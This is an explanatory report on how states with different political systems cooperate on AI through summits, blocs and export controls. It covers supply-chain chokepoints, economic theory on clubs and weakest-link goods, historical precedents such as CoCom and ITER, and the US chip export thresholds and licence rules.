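# International AI cooperation between states with different political systems

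## What are the main ways for states to cooperate on AI?

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) through treaties, summits, standards bodies, investment deals and export licences. Democracies, one-party states and monarchies all take part, and they often deal with one another. An arrangement's architecture is the set of rules and bodies that determines who cooperates, on what, and with what obligations. Most of what governments have tried uses one of three architectures: arrangements open to states on both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China, blocs that expect loyalty, and export controls, under which the holder of a scarce technology decides who gets it. A government's options depend a good deal on what it can supply and what it has to buy.

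### The AI stack and its chokepoints

The AI stack is the set of layers AI depends on, from minerals, chips and energy to data centres, models and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it into 14 layers and 137 elements, and traces who supplies each one across 47 countries and territories. American and Chinese firms operate in most or all of the layers, while most other countries have a handful of positions, often in one or two layers. Some layers are chokepoints, where so few suppliers have control that they can cut others off. *Chokepoints in global supply chains* (Gambacorta, 2026) adds a second condition, that substitutes are limited, because a monopolist has little power over a buyer who can switch to another material or machine.

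China holds the strong position at the bottom of the stack. According to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (2026), it has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that reach US chipmakers originate there. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that the United States cannot realistically become self-sufficient in chips, though second suppliers and mineral reserves could greatly reduce China's leverage.

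One layer up, the United States and its partners jointly hold the advantage. American firms design most AI chips, and Nvidia alone accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models), according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). One company in Taiwan, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. It relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits and are made only by the Dutch firm ASML. Each machine costs over $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo's survey of the industry. The high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor comes from just three firms, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. An "American" AI chip therefore depends on Dutch, Taiwanese and often South Korean companies, so Washington needs other governments' help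 to withhold it reliably. Chokepoints can also erode, and ORF Middle East points to China's progress towards its own lithography prototype.

Cheap energy gives a state little bargaining power, partly because many countries have it. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) models trade in compute among 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12–20%, because hardware makes up most of the cost and its price is about the same everywhere. Modest doubts about a country's regulation, finance or political alignment with its customers can cancel out the saving. The speed of building data centres matters more than the price of power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates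 (UAE) as the most competitive places to build, largely because big projects move fastest there.

Data centres are where the imbalance between countries is easiest to see. The United States has 5,427 of them, more than ten times as many as any other country, by Stanford HAI's count. Estimates of who has the compute inside them vary with the method:

- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, working from customs records and domestic production, estimates that since 2022 some 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.
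- A Taiwanese news report on the same research, 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but leans on weaker models.
- An older count by Epoch AI, of the performance of AI computing clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%.
- MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's chart of 2025–26 estimates, has the same two figures and puts the European Union below 5%.

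China's share of the world's AI compute is hard to estimate, partly because some of its chips are smuggled in. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all China's compute, but its range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The US would still lead at any number in that range. Epoch AI also estimates that just five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

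AI companies can operate in a different country from the one where they are based, which matters for diplomacy. Liu and Turobov link Swiss-headquartered firms to nine positions in the supply chain, but activity on Swiss soil to only one. Vietnamese-headquartered firms are linked to one position, and activity in Vietnam to four. Neither kind of link proves that a government has control. An American company's data centre in the Gulf, for instance, is subject to two legal systems, and each government has some power over it.

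Models are harder to restrict than chips. US developers released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers five, according to Stanford HAI, whose figures come from a hand-picked list rather than a full count. Many models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run them, and a supplier cannot withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it. Applications, the products that firms build on models, are the layer that most countries can enter without needing anyone's permission.

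### How four governments treat AI at home

Political systems differ in who may tell an AI company what to do. *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), by CERRE, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Microsoft, compares governments by how much direct control the state has over AI and how much private power is concentrated in a few firms.

In the United States, the federal government long left AI largely to companies. President Biden's administration relied on voluntary safeguards agreed with seven leading developers and on an executive order that mostly asked federal agencies for assessments, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024). President Trump's administration changed course with its 2025 AI Action Plan, which CERRE interprets as an attempt to gain government influence over the whole AI stack, chiefly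 to win the race with China. CERRE judges that this brings federal policy closer to the Chinese model. California and New York have meanwhile passed AI laws closer to the Biden approach, and the conflict between the states and the federal government is unresolved.

China has binding rules on AI, and its companies follow the state's lead. Separate regulations cover algorithms, synthetic content and generative AI. The generative AI rules, in force since August 2023, restrict chatbots from producing "fake and harmful information", which includes subversion of state power. The Carnegie Endowment sees controlling information as the main motive, more than protecting individual rights, and noted in 2024 that officials had already loosened some rules because they feared stifling industry. According to CERRE, China's broad policy has been steady since a 2017 development plan, but it now increasingly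 covers spreading AI through the economy as well as building it.

The European Union (EU) regulates AI according to risk. Its AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024, bans a few uses, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It sets stricter duties for high-risk applications and enforces them with fines. Its stated aim is to protect fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law without hampering innovation. The EU also uses competition law to disperse the power of large technology firms. Because the leading AI companies are mostly American, much of European AI policy governs foreign companies.

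India has tried to offer developing countries a lighter model that encourages domestic innovation while keeping citizens safe. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment wrote that the form of India's rules was still unclear. The government has since chosen, for now, to rely on existing law and on guidelines published in November 2025, which advise against a separate AI statute. A country's political system is therefore a poor guide to how it governs AI. India, a democracy, is some way from the EU on regulation, while the United States has moved towards China on state direction.

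### Three architectures

In a multi-aligned arrangement, members can have different political systems and belong to rival groupings. The AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023 is a small example. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, took part and agreed to commission a shared scientific report on the state of AI.

A bloc is a grouping that is led by one power or defined by shared values and expects loyalty from its members. The strictest blocs impose an exclusivity condition, which bars members from joining a competing grouping. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy propose a bloc defined by values, in which democracies would pool their land, power generation, capital and supply chains so that authoritarian states do not set the terms of AI. Blocs led by a single power can include states with different values. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* examines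 American AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, neither of which is a democracy. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping launched in December 2025, is the most obvious candidate for a bloc today, and some would also call WAICO a bloc. WAICO is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, founded in Shanghai in July 2026 on China's proposal. Whether either grouping demands loyalty depends on its terms.

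An export control is a law requiring government permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go to foreign users. It counts as a way to cooperate because permission can come with conditions, which work much like the terms of an agreement, except that one side writes them. In December 2024 the US government barred exports of high-bandwidth memory to China, including foreign-made chips, and added 140 Chinese semiconductor firms to a list that generally bars them from doing business with US companies, as The Star's *Chip war* (2024) reported. Covering foreign-made chips let Washington restrict what other countries' firms sold. The controls continue to expand, and in November 2026 the United States restricted China's access to data centres abroad, as Chris Miller noted in The Straits Times' *The chip war’s next battleground* (2026).

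In practice, states combine these approaches. A government can impose export controls, lead a bloc whose members get licences more easily, and still send a delegation to a summit with its rival.

### Multi-alignment, non-alignment and neutrality

Multi-alignment is a state's policy of working with rival powers at the same time, choosing partners issue by issue. People often confuse it with the older idea of non-alignment, which is mainly about staying out of rival blocs. The Non-Aligned Movement, founded in Belgrade in 1961, gathered states that refused to join either Cold War superpower's military alliance. India helped found that movement but is now multi-aligned. It meets the United States, Japan and Australia in the Quad, a security partnership, and China and Russia in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

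Neutrality is a legal status in war. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state must not give military help to either side, and the warring parties must respect its territory. Neutrality does not affect whose AI chips a state buys in peacetime. A multi-aligned state need not be neutral. Turkey, for example, is a NATO member that maintains ties with Russia.

Universal membership is a feature of organisations such as the United Nations (UN), whereas multi-alignment is a foreign policy. Every state can join a universal organisation, so none has to choose partners. For example, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and scientific agency, adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. A multi-aligned arrangement can be far smaller. Five states could form one, as long as they set no political test for entry and don't bar members from working with others.

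### The regime complex

International AI governance is a regime complex, which the Carnegie Endowment defines as "a collage of overlapping multilateral arrangements" with different actors, functions and principles. No single body governs AI, and most scholars of the subject doubt that one will. Climate policy, the standard example of a regime complex, has a UN convention, a scientific panel, funds for poorer countries and a network of cities, none of which is in charge of the others.

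The rival idea was a single strong agency. In 2023 three of OpenAI's founders proposed a superintelligence counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment judged that the search for one institution had faded within a year. It favours many bodies because explaining the science, widening access and restraining military use are different jobs that suit different memberships, and because governments can start on most of them without waiting years for a treaty. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) compares this approach to the internet, which runs on a loose set of organisations with no central governor. It argues that overlapping efforts provide natural experiments and that one failure does not bring down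 the rest.

The analogy is limited because, as Kerry and colleagues acknowledge, AI raises a much broader set of policy questions than moving data between networks. The Carnegie Endowment also lists the drawbacks of a regime complex: gaps, contradictions, and "forum shopping", where a government dissatisfied with one body turns to another or sets up its own. It cites cyberspace as a warning, a field badly fragmented by discord among the major powers. Having several bodies helps if one of them fails, but not if the state whose conduct matters most has stayed out of all of them. The idea of a regime complex also doesn't settle which part should do what, so multi-aligned arrangements, blocs and export controls can all be part of one.

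### What cooperation can supply

Governments want four things from all this, which match fairly closely the functions the Carnegie Endowment assigns to AI governance.

Cooperation on safety aims to reduce accidents and misuse, and it begins with a shared understanding of what AI systems can do. The companies that build the systems hold most of that knowledge, so an arrangement that excludes their home governments has little information to draw on. Cooperation on access provides chips, compute, models and skills to countries that lack them. Unlike safety, access is something a supplier can refuse to outsiders, so it is a natural benefit for blocs to reserve for their members, and refusing it is all that export controls do.

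Common rules let a company sell the same product in several countries and give citizens comparable protection in each. Kerry and colleagues expect like-minded allies to cooperate most deeply on AI, and wider groups to find less common ground. But a shallow rule that binds both the United States and China may do more good than a thorough one that doesn't bind either country.

Cooperation to avoid war covers military uses of AI and the crises they could set off. It leaves the least choice about which states to include. Kerry and colleagues argue that limits on military AI depend on the United States and China, because no broader consensus is possible until those two agree. A bloc that includes only one of them may deter the other, but it cannot set the limits alone.

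## When does a small club of states do better than a wide agreement?

A small club of willing states tends to achieve more than a wide agreement when every member has to accept the same duties and outsiders can't undo the members' work. If either condition fails, a wide agreement may achieve more. Economists and political scientists reached this conclusion by studying trade, pollution and disease, and governments have tried both approaches with earlier technologies.

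### Depth against breadth

The breadth of an agreement is how many states join it, and its depth is how far it changes what they do. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that organisations that start small and admit more states gradually tend to end up deeper than those that start large.

*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) simplifies their model. Eleven states share a body of water and are ranked from the one that wants the least pollution to the one that wants the most. Members vote on a single limit for all members. If all eleven belong, the sixth state's preference wins, because it is in the middle. If only the first five belong, the third state's preference wins. That limit is stricter, but the six states outside the agreement can pollute as much as they like.

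World trade offers some evidence that smaller clubs can do better. Bearce and Eldredge, in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, studied the World Trade Organization and its predecessor, the GATT, and found that each did less to promote trade between its members as membership grew. A draft of *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* points to the practice of deciding by consensus, which lets every new member block decisions. It adds that the problem can appear years after an organization is founded.

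Gilligan replies that the trade-off comes from assuming that a treaty gives all its members identical duties, which many treaties don't. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, both let members' emissions differ. In his main example, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty that includes all five reduces the total to 2.182, even though the fifth state still emits 1.34. If the other four exclude it, the total is 3.465. The four also emit more under the smaller treaty, because the fifth state's cut was part of what made their own deeper cuts worthwhile.

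Gilligan acknowledges that the laggard would most like to stay outside the agreement and enjoy cleaner water while its neighbours make the cuts, and that it signs only because the model requires every invited state to agree, so refusing means more talks and no cuts by anyone. Real treaties seldom need every invited state's agreement to go ahead. Gilligan therefore makes a good case that a wide agreement with unequal duties is worth having, but a weaker case that states will reach one.

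Unequal duties are also harder to negotiate. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, find that offering every state the same deal wastes incentives on those that would have complied for less, while tailoring a deal to each one multiplies the bargaining required. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, adds that tailored deals are unstable. Suppose three countries decide by majority and split a gain of 300 equally. Two of them can then propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, and a different pair can overturn that split. He thinks Kyoto's individual targets suffered from this instability, and prefers one carbon price for all, with an exception for poor countries.

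Some problems need a single policy. Gilligan's example is Europe's currency union, whose members share one money supply. A technical standard for labelling AI-generated images would be similar, since most of its value would come from everyone using it.

Other research suggests that the trade-off between breadth and depth depends on the kind of agreement. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it affects the first agreement in a large group, whose members want different things, but not follow-up agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth should not be treated as a single quantity. For instance, an agreement can have precise obligations but weak enforcement, and states may object more to precise obligations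 than to strong enforcement, or the reverse.

### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, ten states negotiate over AI safety. Four are keen and would each put 10 units of effort into testing, security and supervision of developers. The other six are reluctant and would each accept at most 3.

| Arrangement | Effort | Result if efforts add up | Result if the least careful developer decides |
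|---|---|---|---|
| Wide agreement, uniform duties | Ten states make 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Club of the four keen states | Four make 10, six make 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Wide agreement, differentiated duties | Four make 10, six make 3 | 58 | 3 |

If safety depends on the sum of states' efforts, the club does better than the uniform agreement, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect, and differentiated duties do better than both, as Gilligan would expect. The club's advantage over the uniform agreement depends on the numbers. With ten reluctant states instead of six, the uniform agreement would do better, with a total of 42 against the club's 40. If safety depends on the least careful developer, the club achieves nothing, because that developer is outside it.

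The example assumes that the ten states are equally important, that outsiders make no effort, and that keen states do no more than the agreement requires. But most safety rules set a minimum, and if the keen states went beyond it, the uniform agreement would also reach 58.

AI departs from these assumptions in several ways. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, so a club of four that included both could matter more than an agreement among a hundred others. Companies in states outside the club would still take some care, if only to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. AI developers compete, so one state's caution depends on its rivals' caution. If the keen states feared losing ground to outsiders and cut their effort from 10 to 7, the club's total would fall to 28, below the uniform agreement's 30. Safety effort also has no agreed unit, so it is hard to tell whether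 a state's effort is 10 or 3.

### Weakest links

The last column of the table describes a weakest-link good, which is only as strong as the smallest contribution to it. A flood wall around an island is the usual example, since water comes in at the lowest point. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), contrasts such goods with those that depend on total effort, like cutting greenhouse gases, and those that need only one successful effort, like deflecting an asteroid.

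With a weakest-link good, any effort above that of the state doing the least is wasted. The differentiated agreement in the example takes a total effort of 58 but protects its members no better than the uniform one, which takes 30. The keen states would do better to help the others. If they could transfer their effort freely, the same 58 spread evenly over ten states would raise the minimum from 3 to 5.8.

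Whether help works depends on why a state is the weakest link. In Barrett's main example, disease eradication, the last country with the disease usually wants to be rid of it but lacks money or doctors. An AI developer, however, may be careless because testing takes time and a competitor is close behind, and its government may even approve. Money and training would do less good in that case, and the other states would need to offer something valuable or threaten to withhold it.

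AI safety includes all three kinds of good. If one company releases an open-weight model that can help people make a pathogen, other companies' precautions are of little use, although governments can still limit the damage by checking orders for synthetic DNA. Safety research is nearly the opposite, because a technique for detecting deception in models helps everyone once somebody publishes it. A club of the most capable states is therefore a sensible way to fund such research, and adding reluctant members might only slow it down. Many everyday harms, such as those from a faulty medical chatbot, mainly affect the country that allowed the product, so they need less international agreement of any kind.

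A weakest-link agreement on AI needs to include only the states whose developers could cause the harm. For the most capable models, that is a handful of countries today, but the number will grow as the technology gets cheaper. Existing arrangements are a fairly weak foundation for such an agreement. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most significant ones.

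### Clubs that penalise outsiders

Nordhaus starts from free-riding, which means benefiting from something others have paid for. A country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it cuts too little. In his simplified model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the global damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If there are ten equal countries, each sets its price at 10% of the efficient level. With the actual distribution of national incomes, the average price is about 12% of that level.

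Voluntary coalitions do barely better than countries acting alone. In the model, when countries are identical, only groups of two or three are stable, because each new member raises the effort expected of everyone, which makes leaving more attractive. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of real treaties, which found few that got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway. The successful ones included penalties in areas outside the treaty's subject, such as trade restrictions.

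For Nordhaus, a successful club has four features:

- It has something to share that resembles a public good.
- Every member gains from belonging, even after paying its dues.
- Members can exclude or penalise outsiders at fairly low cost to themselves.
- No one wants to leave.

His proposed climate club would set a minimum carbon price for members and put a uniform tariff on imports from everyone else. He tested it in a model with 15 regions, and none joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of 2% or more was enough for full membership, and at $50 a tariff of 5% got almost all the available benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff didn't bring every region in. The cost of meeting the target rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not, so many countries would pay the penalty instead of joining.

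A tariff would give the United States, for example, an incentive to join the club. With a carbon price of $25 and all the other rich countries in the club, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff.

A later test was less favourable to clubs but still supported them. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, calculates that such a club could achieve 33–68% of what ideal worldwide carbon pricing would. Carbon border taxes without a club would achieve 3.4%. Clubs can also set different obligations for different countries. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) would give low-emitting developing countries until 2055 to reach net zero, and would allow lower tariffs on those that stay out.

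A club that penalizes outsiders depends on them not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes they won't, and would amend trade law to forbid it. He warns that the danger to the trading system is serious enough to weigh against the benefits. China and the United States have both retaliated in trade disputes, and neither would be likely to accept a penalty from a club led by the other.

An AI safety club would only partly meet Nordhaus's conditions. Outsiders would also benefit from the accidents it prevented, so members would have to tie membership to something they can withhold, such as chips, advanced models or access to their markets. A small tariff earns money for the country that imposes it, but refusing to sell chips costs the seller revenue, so each member would be tempted to let its own companies sell. The failure at $100 a ton also suggests that penalties may not secure demanding commitments.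 A government that considers frontier AI vital to its security would probably bear a heavy penalty rather than accept strict limits.

### Weaponised interdependence

Some states can penalise others far more effectively than their share of world trade would suggest. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) attributes this to the shape of economic networks. Businesses prefer to connect to whatever is already well connected, so a few hubs come to handle most of the traffic. A government with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

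Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telegrams, not to coerce anyone. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and a bank without it could hardly do business abroad. The United States and its European allies could use SWIFT to gather information and to exclude their opponents, as long as they agreed.

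A government that controls a hub can use it only if it has laws and agencies that let it give orders to the companies involved. The United States could collect huge amounts of information from the internet because so much traffic passed through American firms, but it had no comparable legal means to make those firms cut off other countries. Where several governments control the hubs, they have to coordinate. Some markets have no hub to control. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has many sellers.

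The supply of advanced chips seems to be concentrated in a few hubs, more like the SWIFT financial messaging network than like the oil market, and current US chip controls depend on that concentration. Cloud companies also know who is renting large amounts of compute, which could give their home governments something like the "panopticon effect", where a state gathers information through the network hubs under its jurisdiction.

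The same theory predicts that this power weakens with use, because targets and countries that fear they are next look for substitutes. Farrell and Newman report that when the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, the Chinese government began seriously reconsidering its reliance on foreign chips. They think the greater danger to the United States is that its allies will do the same, because allies control other important hubs and could build credible alternatives. A club that relies on a chokepoint therefore has to keep its members content and should save the threat for important cases.

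### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the closest Cold War example of a club that controlled a technology chokepoint. The United States and its European allies created it in 1949 to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and later from China. It grew to include Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland, for a total of 17 members. CoCom had no treaty, but its members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could block an exception.

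Soviet computing fell years behind, though it is hard to say how much CoCom contributed. Central planning also held the industry back, and Soviet engineers got round the controls by copying Western machines, including IBM's System/360. CoCom's members disagreed about how strict to be, and Britain abandoned the tighter rules for China in 1957. Even this small club of allies had trouble policing its own companies. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union equipment for making quieter submarine propellers.

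CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia, and has since grown to 42, but China is not a member. Members agree on lists of sensitive goods and tell one another about some of their sales and refusals, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and none can veto another's. Changing the lists takes consensus. Russia has held up additions since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the United States, Japan and several European countries have instead introduced matching national controls on items such as quantum computers.

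This looks like the trade-off between breadth and depth, since membership doubled and the obligations became weaker. But the common enemy disappeared at the same time, and CoCom might have loosened its rules even with its original 17 members.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) names the Wassenaar Arrangement as one inspiration for a system that could halt dangerous AI training runs worldwide. Wassenaar is a poor model for that, because it can't compel any member to refuse a sale. CoCom was stricter, but its task was easier because the Soviet bloc was a minor customer for Western industry, while China has been one of the largest markets for chips.

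### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In 1964 the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded Intelsat to run a single worldwide satellite network for telephone calls and television. At first an American company, Comsat, managed the system and held more than half the votes. The Soviet Union objected to American dominance and stayed out. In 1971 it and eight other communist states founded a rival, Intersputnik, in which each member had one vote.

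Intersputnik's formal rules were more equal than Intelsat's, but Intelsat had the better service. Its satellites covered the globe by July 1969, in time to broadcast the first Moon landing. It eventually had more than 100 member states, including China, which joined in 1977. American influence over Intelsat also declined over time. A permanent agreement, in force from 1973, tied votes to each member's use of the network and ended Comsat's majority. Members had to consult Intelsat before using a separate international system, but the agreement did not forbid them from using one.

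Intelsat and Intersputnik divided the world less than their members' politics suggest. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to move their emergency hotline onto satellites, using both Intelsat and a Soviet system so that either could carry messages if the other failed. Germany inherited East Germany's seat in Intersputnik in 1990 and so belonged to both.

Intelsat shows that a group led by one power can attract states with very different governments if it offers a useful service and gives them a growing say. AI lacks one of Intelsat's advantages, because a telephone network becomes more valuable to its members as more countries join, while each new buyer of scarce chips leaves fewer for the others. Letting a rival train a powerful model is also riskier than letting it make phone calls.

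### Smallpox

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox. The WHO's members agreed the next year, but progress was slow until they approved a larger programme, which began in 1967 under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine over the whole campaign. The United States supplied money and specialists, and ran vaccination programmes across West and Central Africa.

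There were over 10 million smallpox cases a year when the larger programme began. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, while that country was at war with Ethiopia, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The campaign had cost about $300 million, and the countries where smallpox was still present paid roughly two-thirds of it.

Eradicating the disease was a weakest-link problem, because it could spread again from the last country that had it. A club of rich countries could have protected its own people only by vaccinating them forever. The superpowers helped the countries least able to stop the disease, and with such help a wide agreement can achieve more than its poorest members could afford on their own.

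The case suggests that rivals can work together against a common danger, but smallpox was unusually well suited to cooperation. No government gained from having cases, so all wanted the same result. The disease was also easy to recognise, so inspectors could confirm that it had gone. The nearest AI equivalent is stopping terrorists from using models to make biological weapons, which no government wants either. Smallpox is a weaker precedent for limits on AI that is useful to armies and companies. Even with smallpox, cooperation didn't extend to military use. Ken Alibek, a senior figure in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, said that the Soviet Union had produced large quantities of the virus as a weapon.

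### ITER

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, grew out of a 1985 meeting between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in Geneva. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the European Community began the design work. The United States left in the late 1990s and came back in 2003. Seven members signed the treaty in 2006: China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER is a small club, but its members have different political systems and several are rivals.

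Members of the ITER fusion project have different duties. The EU covers about 45% of the construction cost and the other members about 9% each, mostly by making components, and all of them get access to the resulting technology. The arrangement has lasted. Russia kept delivering parts after it invaded Ukraine, and China and the United States have both stayed in while restricting trade with each other.

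The ITER fusion project has been slow and expensive. Work shared among so many suppliers is difficult to coordinate, and in 2022 engineers found defects in major components that had already arrived. The reactor was originally due to start operating in 2016, but under a schedule presented in 2024, research will begin in 2034 and full fusion experiments in 2039. The estimated cost has risen from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion.

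ITER, the international fusion project, shows that rival states can share the work and results of a large scientific project for decades, and it is sometimes suggested as a model for a joint international AI laboratory. But fusion was far from commercial use when ITER's members signed, so none of them gave up a lead by taking part, and governments owned most of the relevant knowledge. In AI, private companies own much of the relevant knowledge and already make money from it, and they would learn little from a laboratory that took 20 years to open.

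## How do export controls decide who gets advanced AI, and do they work?

The United States controls who gets advanced AI mainly by controlling chip exports. A company needs a licence to export sufficiently fast chips to buyers located or headquartered in certain countries. The controls have probably left China with much less compute than it would have bought in an open market, yet its best models are only months behind the best American ones. The controls have also made access to American technology less predictable for friends of the United States as well as rivals.

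The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the US rules. Unlike CoCom, whose members had to agree on their lists, BIS decides alone and relies on foreign companies to comply. It introduced the AI chip controls in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation and surveillance, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials worried that China would use advanced chips to train models that help design and operate weapons.

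### The performance threshold

BIS needs a measure that separates chips for training large models from chips for playing games. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines with a formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a third. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speeds on datasheets usually include this doubling. Bit length is the size of the numbers, often 8 or 16 bits. A chip typically works twice as fast on numbers half the size, so multiplying by the bit length gives about the same score at either length. If the scores differ, the highest one counts.

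The other measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic circuits in square millimetres. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a proxy for how advanced a chip is. BIS wanted the controls to cover weaker data-centre chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. The density test let it lower the TPP limit without also covering obsolete chips.

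A data-centre chip is in the strictest category if it has either:

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

A lighter category covers data-centre chips with either:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips show how these scores are calculated. Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* lists the H20's speed on 16-bit numbers as 148 trillion operations a second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 2,368, as does multiplying its 8-bit speed of 296 trillion by 8. Nvidia advertises a 16-bit speed of 1,979 trillion for the H200, but that figure includes a shortcut for data with many zeros, which BIS's definition leaves out. Without the shortcut, the speed is 989.5 trillion and the TPP is 15,832,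 the score in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. posts official H200 and MI325X AI GPU export rules to China*. Dividing the H20's TPP by its published density of 2.9 implies about 817 square millimetres of logic. Both chips use the same GH100 design, so the H200's density is about 19.

| | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 148 | 989.5 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | about 19 |
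| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Category | Neither | Strictest |

The H20 falls outside the lighter category by 32 points of total processing performance (TPP) and a small margin of performance density. Tom's Hardware explains that Nvidia had cut the chip down to stay within the limits. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 limit and almost ten times the 1,600 limit for very dense chips.

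The scores leave out memory. Training a model depends mostly on processing speed, but running one (inference) often depends on how fast the chip can fetch data. The H20 fetches data at 83% of the H200's speed, despite having only 15% of its TPP. SemiAnalysis calculated that one of the chips Nvidia designed for China was over 20% faster than the H100, the H200's predecessor, at running language models. Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that BIS set its thresholds before inference mattered much to frontier development. Developers now use inference to generate training data and for reinforcement learning, so a chip below the thresholds can still help them a great deal.

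### Licences

Whether a chip above the threshold needs a licence depends on where it is going and who is buying it. In CSET's examples under the 2023 rules, BIS would probably refuse a licence to send an H100 to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve one for the Saudi subsidiary of OVHcloud, a French company. An H100 for a German subsidiary of China's Tencent would get an individual review. The 2023 rules were the first in which BIS used a customer's headquarters in this way, to stop Chinese companies from getting around the controls by building their data centres abroad.

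A "presumption of denial" means that BIS will refuse unless there is a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review" it has an open mind, and can attach conditions. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from presumed denial to individual review. It covered chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, which includes the H200. Exporters had to certify, among other things, that:

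- no American customer would wait longer as a result,
- shipments of the product to China and Macau would be at most half of those to US customers,
- the buyer would screen its own customers, including those using the chips remotely, and
- an independent laboratory in the United States would test samples before shipment.

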